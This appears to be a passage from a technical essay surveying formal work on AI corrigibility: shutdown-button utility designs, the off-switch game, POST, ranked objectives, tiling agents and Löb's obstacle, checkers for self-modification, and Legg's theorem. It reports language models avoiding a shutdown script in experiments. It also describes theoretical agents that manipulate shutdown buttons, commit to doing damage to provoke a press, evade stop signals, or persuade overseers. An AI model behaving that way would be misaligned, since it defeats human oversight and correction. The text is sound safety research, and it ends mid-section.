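Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would remove the incentive to resist. In their model, an agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed its shutdown button, and then acts again. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal operation and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent will:

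1. shut down if someone presses the button;
2. not prevent a press;
3. not cause a press;
4. build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise maximise U_N.

The obvious method is to apply U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose a robot earns 10 if it keeps running and there is a 50% chance of a press. It can give up 1 of those 10 points to lower the chance to 10%, or give up the same amount to raise it to 90%. Its expected utility then depends on how much shutdown is worth to it:

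| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The robot leaves the button alone only if shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25. That range shrinks as interference becomes easier, and it moves whenever the robot's prospects change. For example, a robot that unexpectedly wins a valuable contract now has a reason to stop people from pressing the button.

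*Utility indifference* is an attempt to keep the two sides equal at all times. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people. A very intelligent AI could take control of the detonator or of the person, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent instead. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does. Here a is its first action and

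f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The adjustment f(a) adds the utility the agent would have expected from staying on and subtracts the utility it expects from shutdown, so a press and no press are worth the same to the agent whatever its first action. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not accept even the smallest loss just to make a press more or less likely. Before it looks at the button, it behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button.

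Because of this false certainty, the method fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would take an extra hour. The agent won't spend the hour, even if U_S heavily penalises machines that keep running after a press, because f(a) cancels the penalty.

It can also fail the second and third. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button then stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The adjustment gives the agent 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm. For the same reason, it would remove an arm that presses the button after heads. With higher stakes, such an agent might take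 large gambles and arrange to be switched off if they fail. If it can't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage after bad news so that people will press it.

Soares and colleagues thought that calculating the expectations differently might fix the coin problem. The building-site problem seemed harder to them, because the cancellation that causes it is central to the method. They also assumed that somebody can write down U_S, but it is unclear what a robot should do if the command comes while it is lifting a steel beam over a street. A more basic assumption fails for the neural networks of 2026, which have no known U_N that engineers could balance against U_S.

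### Uncertainty about what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with an incentive to keep its off switch. The robot tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off for a value of 0, or defer by announcing the action and letting the human allow it or press the switch.

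Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human knows U and chooses correctly, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action when U is −10. So the robot defers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

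People make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p

When p is 0.1, deferring is worth 5 and the robot still defers. When p is 0.4, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting, and when p is higher than that, the robot bypasses the human.

The more confident the robot is, the fewer human mistakes it tolerates. If the action is good with probability q, and q is above one half, acting is worth 20q − 10 and deferring is worth 10q − 10p. The robot therefore defers only if p, the human's chance of being wrong, is less than 1 − q, its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan will bypass a human who errs 2% of the time.

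Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use a more realistic model of human error, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. The human in this model allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. If β is 5, the human errs about 12% of the time when 10 points are at stake and 45% of the time when only 1 is. The same conflict appears in this model, and a robot that is certain of U defers only to a human who never errs. Sometimes people don't want a robot to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

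Designers could make the robot less confident, but it would then be worse at choosing useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, so capable systems would lose the most.

The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A real system could disable the switch, learn about U in some other way, and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant, and shows that giving either side more information can make the AI defer either more or less.

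Soares and colleagues had already objected to uncertainty as a general solution. They imagine programmers who tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to complain if it does something alarming. The AI would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them, because it is certain that satisfaction is the right thing to maximise. The off-switch theorem has the same gap, since it assumes that the robot correctly understands how people's choices reflect what they want. If the programmers got that wrong, the robot has no built-in reason to let them fix it.

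### No preference about how long to run

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked which assumptions about an agent's preferences cause the shutdown problem. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument and criticises it. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
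- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- It doesn't mind swapping one possible outcome of a gamble for another that it likes equally well.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself.

Thornley proves that if such an agent prefers the outcome it expects with the button unpressed to the one it expects with it pressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause the press. Even the slightest preference is enough when interfering requires no sacrifice. He also proves that more patient agents will sacrifice more to interfere.

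This result need not hold if the agent has no preference either way. An agent with complete preferences must then be exactly indifferent, and any small improvement to one side ends that indifference, as in the table above. Without completeness, the lack of preference can persist after a small improvement, as in Parfit's comparison of law and writing. Thornley proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens during one run. A POST agent prefers the more productive of two one-hour runs but has no preference between any one-hour run and any one-day run. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this proposal, unlike the off-switch game, doesn't need the agent to be uncertain about its goal.

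Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tried this on agents that collect coins in a small grid world, where pressing a button makes the game last longer. Their training method pays an agent less for a run of a given length if it has already chosen that length often. They scored *neutrality* as

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), summed over the possible lengths l

With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses both equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. A second score, *usefulness*, compares the number of coins an agent collects with the most it could have expected in a run of that length. According to Thorstad, the trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

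An agent can have a perfect usefulness score without collecting as many coins as it could. Suppose it can collect 1 coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets 100. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 50.5, yet both get perfect scores. Thorstad calls the difference a safety tax, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the plain number of coins is closer to what people mean by useful. Of the two theorem forms, POST gives up the bound on pointing to get closer to a bound on correcting. This trade may be worthwhile for dangerous systems, but people would need a way to tell the agent when a longer run is better.

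A larger problem is that real systems may not have preferences of the kind Thornley describes. Thorstad reports an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, avoided the shutdown and continued between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction made shutdown the top priority, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. A fixed preference for staying on should not depend so much on the wording of a prompt. These results are evidence against widespread,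 persistent resistance to shutdown, but they also suggest that a theorem about stable preferences would not apply to such models.

Thorstad mainly objects to the assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering as such. His dog would like to eat something it found on a walk but drops it when told to. Likewise, an AI that respects people's wishes would see a difference between obeying a request to shut down and ignoring it. It would also take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses Thornley's theorem to predict that most capable AIs will resist shutdown. But it doesn't help much with proving steerability, because a proof would first have to establish that the AI respects people's wishes, and Thorstad's trust in his dog rests on long experience rather than a proof.

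### Ranked objectives

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the ideas behind the off-switch game and POST with a third. With non-Archimedean utilities, some goods matter so much more than others that no amount of the lesser good can make up for them. Nayebi gets a similar effect with ordinary numbers. His agent has five separate scores, in order of priority:

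1. *Deference*: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything the agent tells people is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Caution*: a penalty for side effects that change what people could still achieve later.
5. *Task*: how well the ordinary work goes.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of scores, with weights far enough apart that a higher-priority score always outweighs the lower ones when they conflict. Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1 and the caution penalty is either 0 or 1. The weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. An agent that waits for approval gets at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, causes side effects and fails at its task. An agent that acts without approval gets at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so waiting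 always scores higher. This works only because the task score is limited, since an unlimited one could outweigh everything else.

Nayebi proves that, in a single round, this agent's best policy is to wait for approval, leave the switch working, tell the truth and avoid side effects, and then to do the task as well as these rules allow. If the agent has learned its scores imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the error.

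Much of this follows from the set-up. The agent earns points for waiting, and in the model waiting can never damage the switch. Soares and colleagues warned against adding penalties for deception to an agent that still has a reason to deceive, because it would search for tricks that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. Nayebi's top score answers part of this criticism by rewarding deference directly. He acknowledges that a true message can leave out something crucial, and relies on the caution score to deal with that.

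The guarantee also doesn't make the agent beneficial. Nayebi describes a careless overseer who approves everything. If an action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1, a perfectly corrigible agent asks permission, receives it and takes the harmful action. To prove that people benefit, he has to assume that the overseer stops the agent whenever its action looks worse than shutdown.

Real agents take many steps, and here the result becomes much weaker. Future rewards may tempt the agent to break a rule now, so each safety margin must be larger than

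2γ/(1 − γ) × (the largest possible reward in one round)

Nayebi calculates that designers can meet this condition only if γ is below 1/3 at best, unless they clip the rewards to a narrower range. At 1/3, a reward five steps away counts for only 1/243 of its value. His own rules for the weights require γ to be below 1/10, because the margin for caution can't exceed the caution weight, while the largest possible reward is more than 4.5 times that weight. Agents that carry out long projects need a γ close to 1. Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards when γ is larger, but doesn't work out how much safety that would provide.

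Errors also accumulate over rounds. Nayebi's bound on the chance of any violation multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term per round. Even if γ is 1/3, ten rounds multiply the error by 29,524.

For trained systems, the hardest assumption to meet is that the learned scores are nearly right in every possible history, because training can check them only in the situations it includes. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have shown how badly an agent could behave in other situations. Thorstad explains that they treat every reward function that fits the training data as equally likely. Suppose an agent in a new situation can either shut down or move to a state that it can keep returning to. For every reward function that favours shutdown, there is another with the rewards of those two states swapped, and a patient enough agent with the swapped function avoids shutdown. If the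 agent can reach many such states, functions that favour shutdown are a small minority.

Thorstad replies that training teaches general lessons. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one. He is right that the assumption of equal likelihood is implausible. But Nayebi's theorem requires a bound that holds in every history, and generalising well in most new situations doesn't provide one.

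### Checking an agent somebody else has changed

An attacker might overwrite the five scores, so Nayebi also asks whether people could check an agent of unknown design. He proves that no program can correctly determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P and does something forbidden only if P finishes. A perfect checker could then determine whether any program ever finishes, which is impossible. This rules out a universal checker, but people can still prove things about a particular agent or a class of agents designed to be checked. Nayebi doubts that developers would accept being limited to such agents.

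The problem becomes solvable if only a fixed number of steps matters. A checker could go through every possible run, but the number of runs doubles with each random bit the agent or its environment uses. Nayebi instead proposes running the agent many times in simulation and estimating how often it breaks the rules. He defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation within those steps, and he claims that sampling can identify such agents efficiently. But his test passes any agent with an estimated violation rate below 1/4, so an agent that disobeys in one run out of ten would almost always pass.

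A stricter test would fail an agent after a single violation. If a thousand independent runs contain no violations, one can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 0.3%. That is useful evidence if the simulation matches the real world, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

### Shutdown as the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) makes being shut down the AI's goal, reversing the rule that an agent must not seek its own shutdown. The AI runs in an inner sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, inside a stronger outer one. If it can break out of the inner sandbox, it can press its own off button, so it should shut itself down before it can escape the outer sandbox or manipulate people. Soares and colleagues had worried that an AI with this goal might do harm to make people press the button. This design tries to remove that motive by letting the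 AI reach the button itself.

The paper states an informal theorem that, under its assumptions, nobody will ever create an AI with dangerous capabilities. It assumes that designers anticipate every dangerous capability when they build the inner sandbox, that capabilities don't jump past the warning stage, and that people respond to a shutdown by holding back. A company in a race might instead build a stronger sandbox and continue.

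The AI must also have shutdown as its goal. The other theorems assume that the agent has the utility function, uncertainty or preferences its designers intended, and none of them shows how to ensure that a trained system does. *The Veto Variable* describes a disagreement about what training will produce. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that training that rewards deference could make corrigibility stable, so that a roughly corrigible system would tend to correct its remaining faults. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has studied whether training produces AIs that scheme to protect their goals, leaves the question open, and no theorem or experiment has settled it.

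## Whether a proof survives learning and self-modification

If engineers prove something about an AI and the AI then rewrites itself, the proof may no longer apply. MIRI's early plan was for each version of the AI to prove, before handing over to a successor, that the successor has the same goals and will require the same proof of its own successors. People would then need to check only the first version.

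Small risks add up over a long chain of rewrites, which is one reason to want proof. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goal, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 rewrites is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The LessWrong wiki page *Tiling Agents* explains that the name "tiling agents" refers to this repeating pattern of successors.

The parcel-counting robot that resists a new goal from people would also reject a rewrite that changed its goal. *The Veto Variable* reports a 2016 result by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues that self-modification is harmless if the agent judges every possible future by its current utility function. An agent that judges each future by the utility function it would have by then is dangerous, since it can get a perfect score by adopting a utility function that rates every future as perfect. An agent that doesn't foresee how a rewrite will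 affect its later choices may be indifferent to the rewrite and so lose its goals.

But an agent that protects its goals in this way also resists correction, so a fixed goal is not enough for premise 3, which requires the agent to remain steerable. The agent must also be able to tell whether a successor has this property, and MIRI's researchers found that Löb's theorem (1955) was an obstacle to this.

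### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, and let □P stand for "T proves P". Someone who trusts T believes □P → P for every statement P: if T proves it, it is true. The logician Martin Löb showed that T itself can hardly ever prove this:

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system cannot show that its own proof of a statement would guarantee the statement's truth unless it can already prove the statement.

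The proof uses a sentence S that amounts to "if T proves S, then P". Kurt Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers makes such self-reference possible.

1. If T proves S, it also proves □S, because it can check its own proof. S and □S together give P. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □S → □P.
2. By assumption, T proves □P → P. Together with step 1, this gives □S → P.
3. But □S → P is what S amounts to, so T has now proved S.
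4. T therefore proves □S as well, and step 2 then gives P.

Löb's theorem also affects theories of belief. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics that satisfy the conditions for Löb's theorem. If an agent can also form sentences about its own beliefs, these logics become inconsistent. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

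### Why a careful agent rejects its own copy

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty for self-modifying AI in a 2013 draft and named it the *Löbian obstacle*. *Working through a small tiling result*, a 2025 post, illustrates it with a program X that has to answer whether it would like some chocolate (the right answer is yes) and whether it accepts a program Y as its successor. A program counts as good if it accepts the chocolate and so does every program in every chain of successors that starts from it. X always accepts the chocolate, and it accepts Y if T proves that Y is good.

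Suppose someone offers X an exact copy of itself.

1. X will accept the copy only if T proves Good(X).
2. X accepts any Y for which T proves Good(Y). If X is good, every such Y must be good too. So if T proves Good(X), it also proves □Good(Y) → Good(Y) for every Y.
3. Let R be a program that refuses chocolate. By step 2, T proves □Good(R) → Good(R).
4. By Löb's theorem, T then proves Good(R).
5. T can also read R's code and prove that R is not good, so T contradicts itself.

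A consistent T therefore cannot prove Good(X), so X rejects a copy of itself, even though X is good if everything T proves is true. X could still accept a successor whose every action it can check in advance, but a more capable successor is useful mainly because it will do things X can't foresee.

Limited computing power doesn't remove the obstacle by itself, since Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources. He used it to show that two programs with quite different code can cooperate if they can read each other's code and each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will.

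### Repairs that keep the proofs

One repair is to give each successor a weaker formal system than its predecessor's. Let T₁ be T₀ plus an axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, but after a hundred handovers the chain reaches T₀ and has to stop. Each successor also has fewer axioms than the agent before it, so it can prove less even if it improves in other ways.

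Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid this descent, described in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Each constructs an infinite chain in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. Löb's theorem still applies, so no agent in the chain can prove that its own system is trustworthy in general. *Paradoxes of rational agency* also considers letting the successor think but not act, making it an assistant that proves theorems. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

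The chocolate program has a neater repair. *Working through a small tiling result* redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that T *proves* to be good in this same sense. X's code already demands such a proof, so T easily proves that X is good, and X accepts its copy. But the guarantee is weaker. When X accepts Y, it has a proof that Y will take the chocolate. For Y's successor Z, it has only a proof that T will prove that Z takes the chocolate, and concluding that Z will take it requires assuming that what T proves is true. *Working through a small tiling result* also acknowledges that the repair is brittle, because X still rejects a harmless program that accepts a successor on a proof that the successor can be proved good.

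### Probabilities in place of proofs

In 2013 Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is very confident in its successor, but not certain, might therefore avoid the obstacle. However, self-reference can make probabilities inconsistent too. Let L be the sentence "this agent gives L a probability below 0.5". An agent that knows exactly what probability it gives L should be certain that L is true if that probability is 0.4, and certain that L is false if it is 0.6. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed in 2013 that an agent should know its own probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small margin. It can then give L a probability of 0.5 and remain unsure which side of 0.5 it is on. This approach is consistent but not computationally feasible.

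Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, can run on a computer, though far too slowly to be practical. It works like a betting market on mathematical statements, with prices as probabilities. Its central guarantee is that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For example, if nobody has had time to compute some remote digit of π, each of the ten possible values should eventually have a probability of about 0.1. A logical inductor also tends, in the long run, to defer to its own future probabilities, so if it learns that it will later give a statement probability p, it gives the statement probability p now.

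These guarantees hold only in the limit. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, and it may make any finite number of bad judgements, one of which might be to approve a disastrous successor. Logical induction also provides beliefs but no rule for acting on them, and attempts to combine it with a suitable decision rule haven't yet produced a theorem about successors.

A commenter on the chocolate post suggested tolerating a small risk at every rewrite, if the risks shrink fast enough. If the first rewrite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 0.2%. This would be good enough for most purposes, but we would need some reason to believe the probabilities. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a reasoner that estimates quantities from incomplete arguments might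 trust itself without running into Löb's theorem. Nobody understands such a reasoner clearly enough to check whether it would.

### Agents inside their own world

In *Embedded Agency*, announced in MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter*, Garrabrant and Demski traced the trouble with successors and several other problems to the fact that a real agent, unlike AIXI, is a small part of the world it models. It therefore can't hold a complete model of that world. The agent is also made of parts, and a part may start to pursue a goal of its own. It also has to delegate to successors more capable than itself.

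Even a simple choice becomes difficult for an agent that can reason about its own code. Suppose it can take either €5 or €10 and looks for proofs of what each choice would bring. It may find a valid proof that if it takes the €10, it gets nothing. It then takes the €5, which makes the proven statement true, because logic counts an if-then statement as true whenever the "if" part is false. Such proofs can exist because of Löb's theorem.

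*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to the problem of successors, using agents that maximise expected utility. It defines trust as not preferring to modify the other agent, and a set of properties tiles if an agent's earlier stages trust its later ones. This definition of trust also covers an AI that trusts people enough not to interfere when they try to change it, which is a large part of corrigibility.

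Ordinary expected-utility maximisers often want to modify themselves. Suppose someone who can predict an agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses the agent $10, so an ordinary agent would refuse. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* has no such motive, because it already does whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

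If such an agent chooses its whole plan at once, tiling follows almost immediately. Demski and colleagues assume that an agent's rewards depend only on its behaviour, not on how it thinks. Any plan that includes a self-modification is then only as good as one with the same outward behaviour and no modification. But realistic agents can't plan their whole lives in one calculation, and this proof doesn't involve trusting a later decision.

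An agent that makes one decision at a time can miss the best outcome. Suppose it must choose between a green and a red button twice, and has no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it believes there is an 80% chance that it chooses red on the other occasion, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it chooses red. It would benefit from rewriting itself to choose green both times.

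Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind has no strict preference for modifying itself, as long as no such coordination problems arise. The proof assumes that each modification changes only one future response, and that the agent can estimate the value of its later action as well as if it already knew which action it would choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The agent may still be indifferent to modifying itself, and an indifferent agent might give up a safety property. The proof also holds for any utility function, so engineers would have to show separately that the preserved properties are safe.

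### Automatic checks on updates

By 2026, companies were using AI systems to help write their successors, and automatic tests were checking many of the changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no checking program that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject every other update. For any such checker, one can write an update that runs the checker on its own code, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected, so either decision is wrong. Even a checker that makes random choices can't keep its error rate to a third or less.

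A gate that requires a proof of improvement, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a "Gödel machine", never accepts a bad update if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many good ones. Missing good updates is safer than accepting bad ones. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves a related limit, that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next self-modification. Like Nayebi's result on universal checkers, neither limit rules out proofs about systems restricted to updates that people can check.

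Developers usually settle for a test with a time limit. Moser and colleagues show how such a test can fail even without an adversary. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. An update makes one task fast and breaks another, which raises the test score to 1 while the number of tasks the agent solves correctly falls to 9. After five such updates, the agent scores 5 on the test and solves only five tasks. The gate accepted every update because each one raised the test score. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

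### Learning as self-modification

Each training step changes a neural network, though the result is not usually called a successor, and ordinary training provides no proof about the new weights. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, which he calls "intuitive speculation", Wyeth gives several reasons to expect such changes to turn even a short algorithm into something like noise. One is that large networks become tangled as they learn. He also cites Legg's theorem, which implies that powerful predictors cannot be short, and Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest algorithm. Finally, he thinks of understanding as compression, and a perfectly compressed file looks like noise because any visible pattern would allow further compression.

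If he is right, reading the original code won't tell anyone what the mature system will do. Some properties can nevertheless stay fixed while everything else changes. Programmers call such a property an *invariant*. They show that it holds at the start and that every step preserves it, and it follows that the property always holds. Here is a small program for a delivery robot that never stops learning:

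```
repeat:
    v ← network(weights, camera)
    if stop_signal is on: v ← 0
    speed ← min(max(v, 0), 5)
    weights ← learn(weights, camera, deliveries)
```

The program always sets a speed between 0 and 5 km/h, and sets it to 0 whenever it reads a stop signal. The proof uses two lines of code and doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so it holds for any weights. It assumes that `learn` changes only the weights, that each pass through the loop finishes in time, and that the motors run at the speed the program sets.

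The robot could also rewrite `network` and `learn` if a separate, fixed checker ensured that the new code couldn't touch anything else. Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle because the checker never has to approve a new checker. The checker would have to reject many harmless rewrites, but Moser and colleagues' result implies that rejecting some is unavoidable.

The invariant covers only the program's variables, but steerability also depends on whether signals reach the robot and how it influences the people who send them. Suppose the robot delivers more parcels when it drives behind a steel wall that blocks the radio, because nobody can stop it there. Training will then favour routes behind the wall. The invariant still holds, since the robot obeys every stop signal it receives, yet people have partly lost control of it. Engineers could make the robot stop unless it receives a fresh permission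 signal every second, but a much more capable system might then learn to persuade people to keep sending permission.

Wyeth would probably accept most of this, because he concludes that safety must be a design property of the algorithm. One commenter on his essay suggests that an elegant, well-understood design could at least block particular failures. For example, an AI with suitably bounded probabilities would not give in to someone who promises an astronomically large reward but is almost certainly lying. The commenter adds that a safe system has to block every kind of failure.

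Some invariants concern learning itself. In *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider a learner that separates examples into two classes with a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this seems to help. A polynomial of degree 999 can match any labels on 1,000 distinct points, even random ones, so a perfect score on the training data provides no assurance about new cases. Wang and colleagues prove that learning guarantees that hold for every source of data survive self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the *capacity* of the whole set of models the learner could reach. Capacity is roughly the number of examples that a set of models can fit however they are labelled.

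A proposed two-gate rule accepts an update only if it improves results on separate test examples by a set margin and keeps the agent's capacity below a limit that depends on the amount of data. The guarantee requires independent examples from one unchanging source, and an agent that alters its surroundings won't have them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the idea to human correction. If an agent's capacity grows without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer generalise. People might then fix every fault they find without changing how the agent behaves in other situations.

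### What became of MIRI's programme

MIRI concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, then moved most of its effort in 2017 to new research that involved more engineering. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained why the institute would now share less of its work by default. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the new research had made less concrete progress than expected and that MIRI was scaling it back. Soares wrote that the new research had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. His verdict concerned only the research that began in 2017, though people sometimes take it to be about tiling agents. MIRI continued its work on agent foundations with a small team that it did not try to expand.

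In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) made policy and public communication its main priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By the end of that year, MIRI (2024) said alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". This was a judgement about time, and MIRI did not claim to have shown that a theory is impossible. One reader objected that only some ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches, many with similar assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence. That seems fair as a point about impossibility, but it does little to help anyone who needs a proof soon.

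Work on the problem continued on a small scale. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned draft with no sign of review, claims that Demski and colleagues' agent need not know the exact value of its future choices. Its errors would carry over into the conclusion without growing, and their average would tend to zero as the agent learns. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (2026) proves that, for some agents that repeatedly extend themselves using imperfect checks, regret grows more slowly than the time they have been running. The proof-checking program Lean verified the proof, but users must still establish that a real system meets its assumptions. Both results concern averages over long periods, and a low average is compatible with one disastrous rewrite. Demski and colleagues next hope for tiling results that allow for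 limited computation, which they expect to be more realistic "if still woefully unrealistic".

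## Legg's theorem that powerful predictors cannot be short

Because no computer can run AIXI, engineers who want to satisfy premise 4 would need a computable substitute. Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no substitute of comparable generality can be short. His theorem is the strongest formal argument against premise 4, although people often infer more from it than he proved.

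### What counts as learning to predict

Legg's predictors guess bits. A predictor is a program that reads any finite string of 0s and 1s and always finishes with a guess at the next bit. It may use as much time and memory as it likes. The sequences it faces are infinite and *computable*, which means that some program writes them out bit by bit. A predictor p *can learn to predict* the sequence x₁x₂x₃… if its mistakes eventually stop:

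there is an m such that, for every n ≥ m, p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁

The number m may be enormous, and nobody has to know its value. The complexity K of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it.

Very simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times, writes down the results as bits and then adds zeros forever. The complexity of this sequence is almost certainly about a million bits. A predictor that always guesses 0 makes about half a million mistakes and then no more. It is harder for a simple predictor to learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity.

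### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Take a predictor that guesses 0 at the start and afterwards guesses that the last bit will repeat. To defeat it, run it at every step and write the opposite of its guess:

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 1010…, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. The pattern is easy to see, so a programmer might patch the predictor to guess 0 for the first two bits and then repeat the bit from two places back. The patched predictor learns 1010…, but applying the same procedure to it produces 11001100…, which is just as simple, and it gets every bit of that sequence wrong.

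The procedure works against any predictor, however clever. The program that writes the defeating sequence consists of the predictor p and a few lines that run it and flip its guess. If those lines take c bits, then

K(defeating sequence) ≤ K(p) + c

and c is the same for every predictor. Random guessing doesn't help. The defeating program can calculate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one, so the predictor does no better than a coin.

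It follows that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Hilary Putnam made an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) reduces the argument to two conditions that a universal method should meet but that no method can meet together. The method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable.

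### How long a powerful predictor must be

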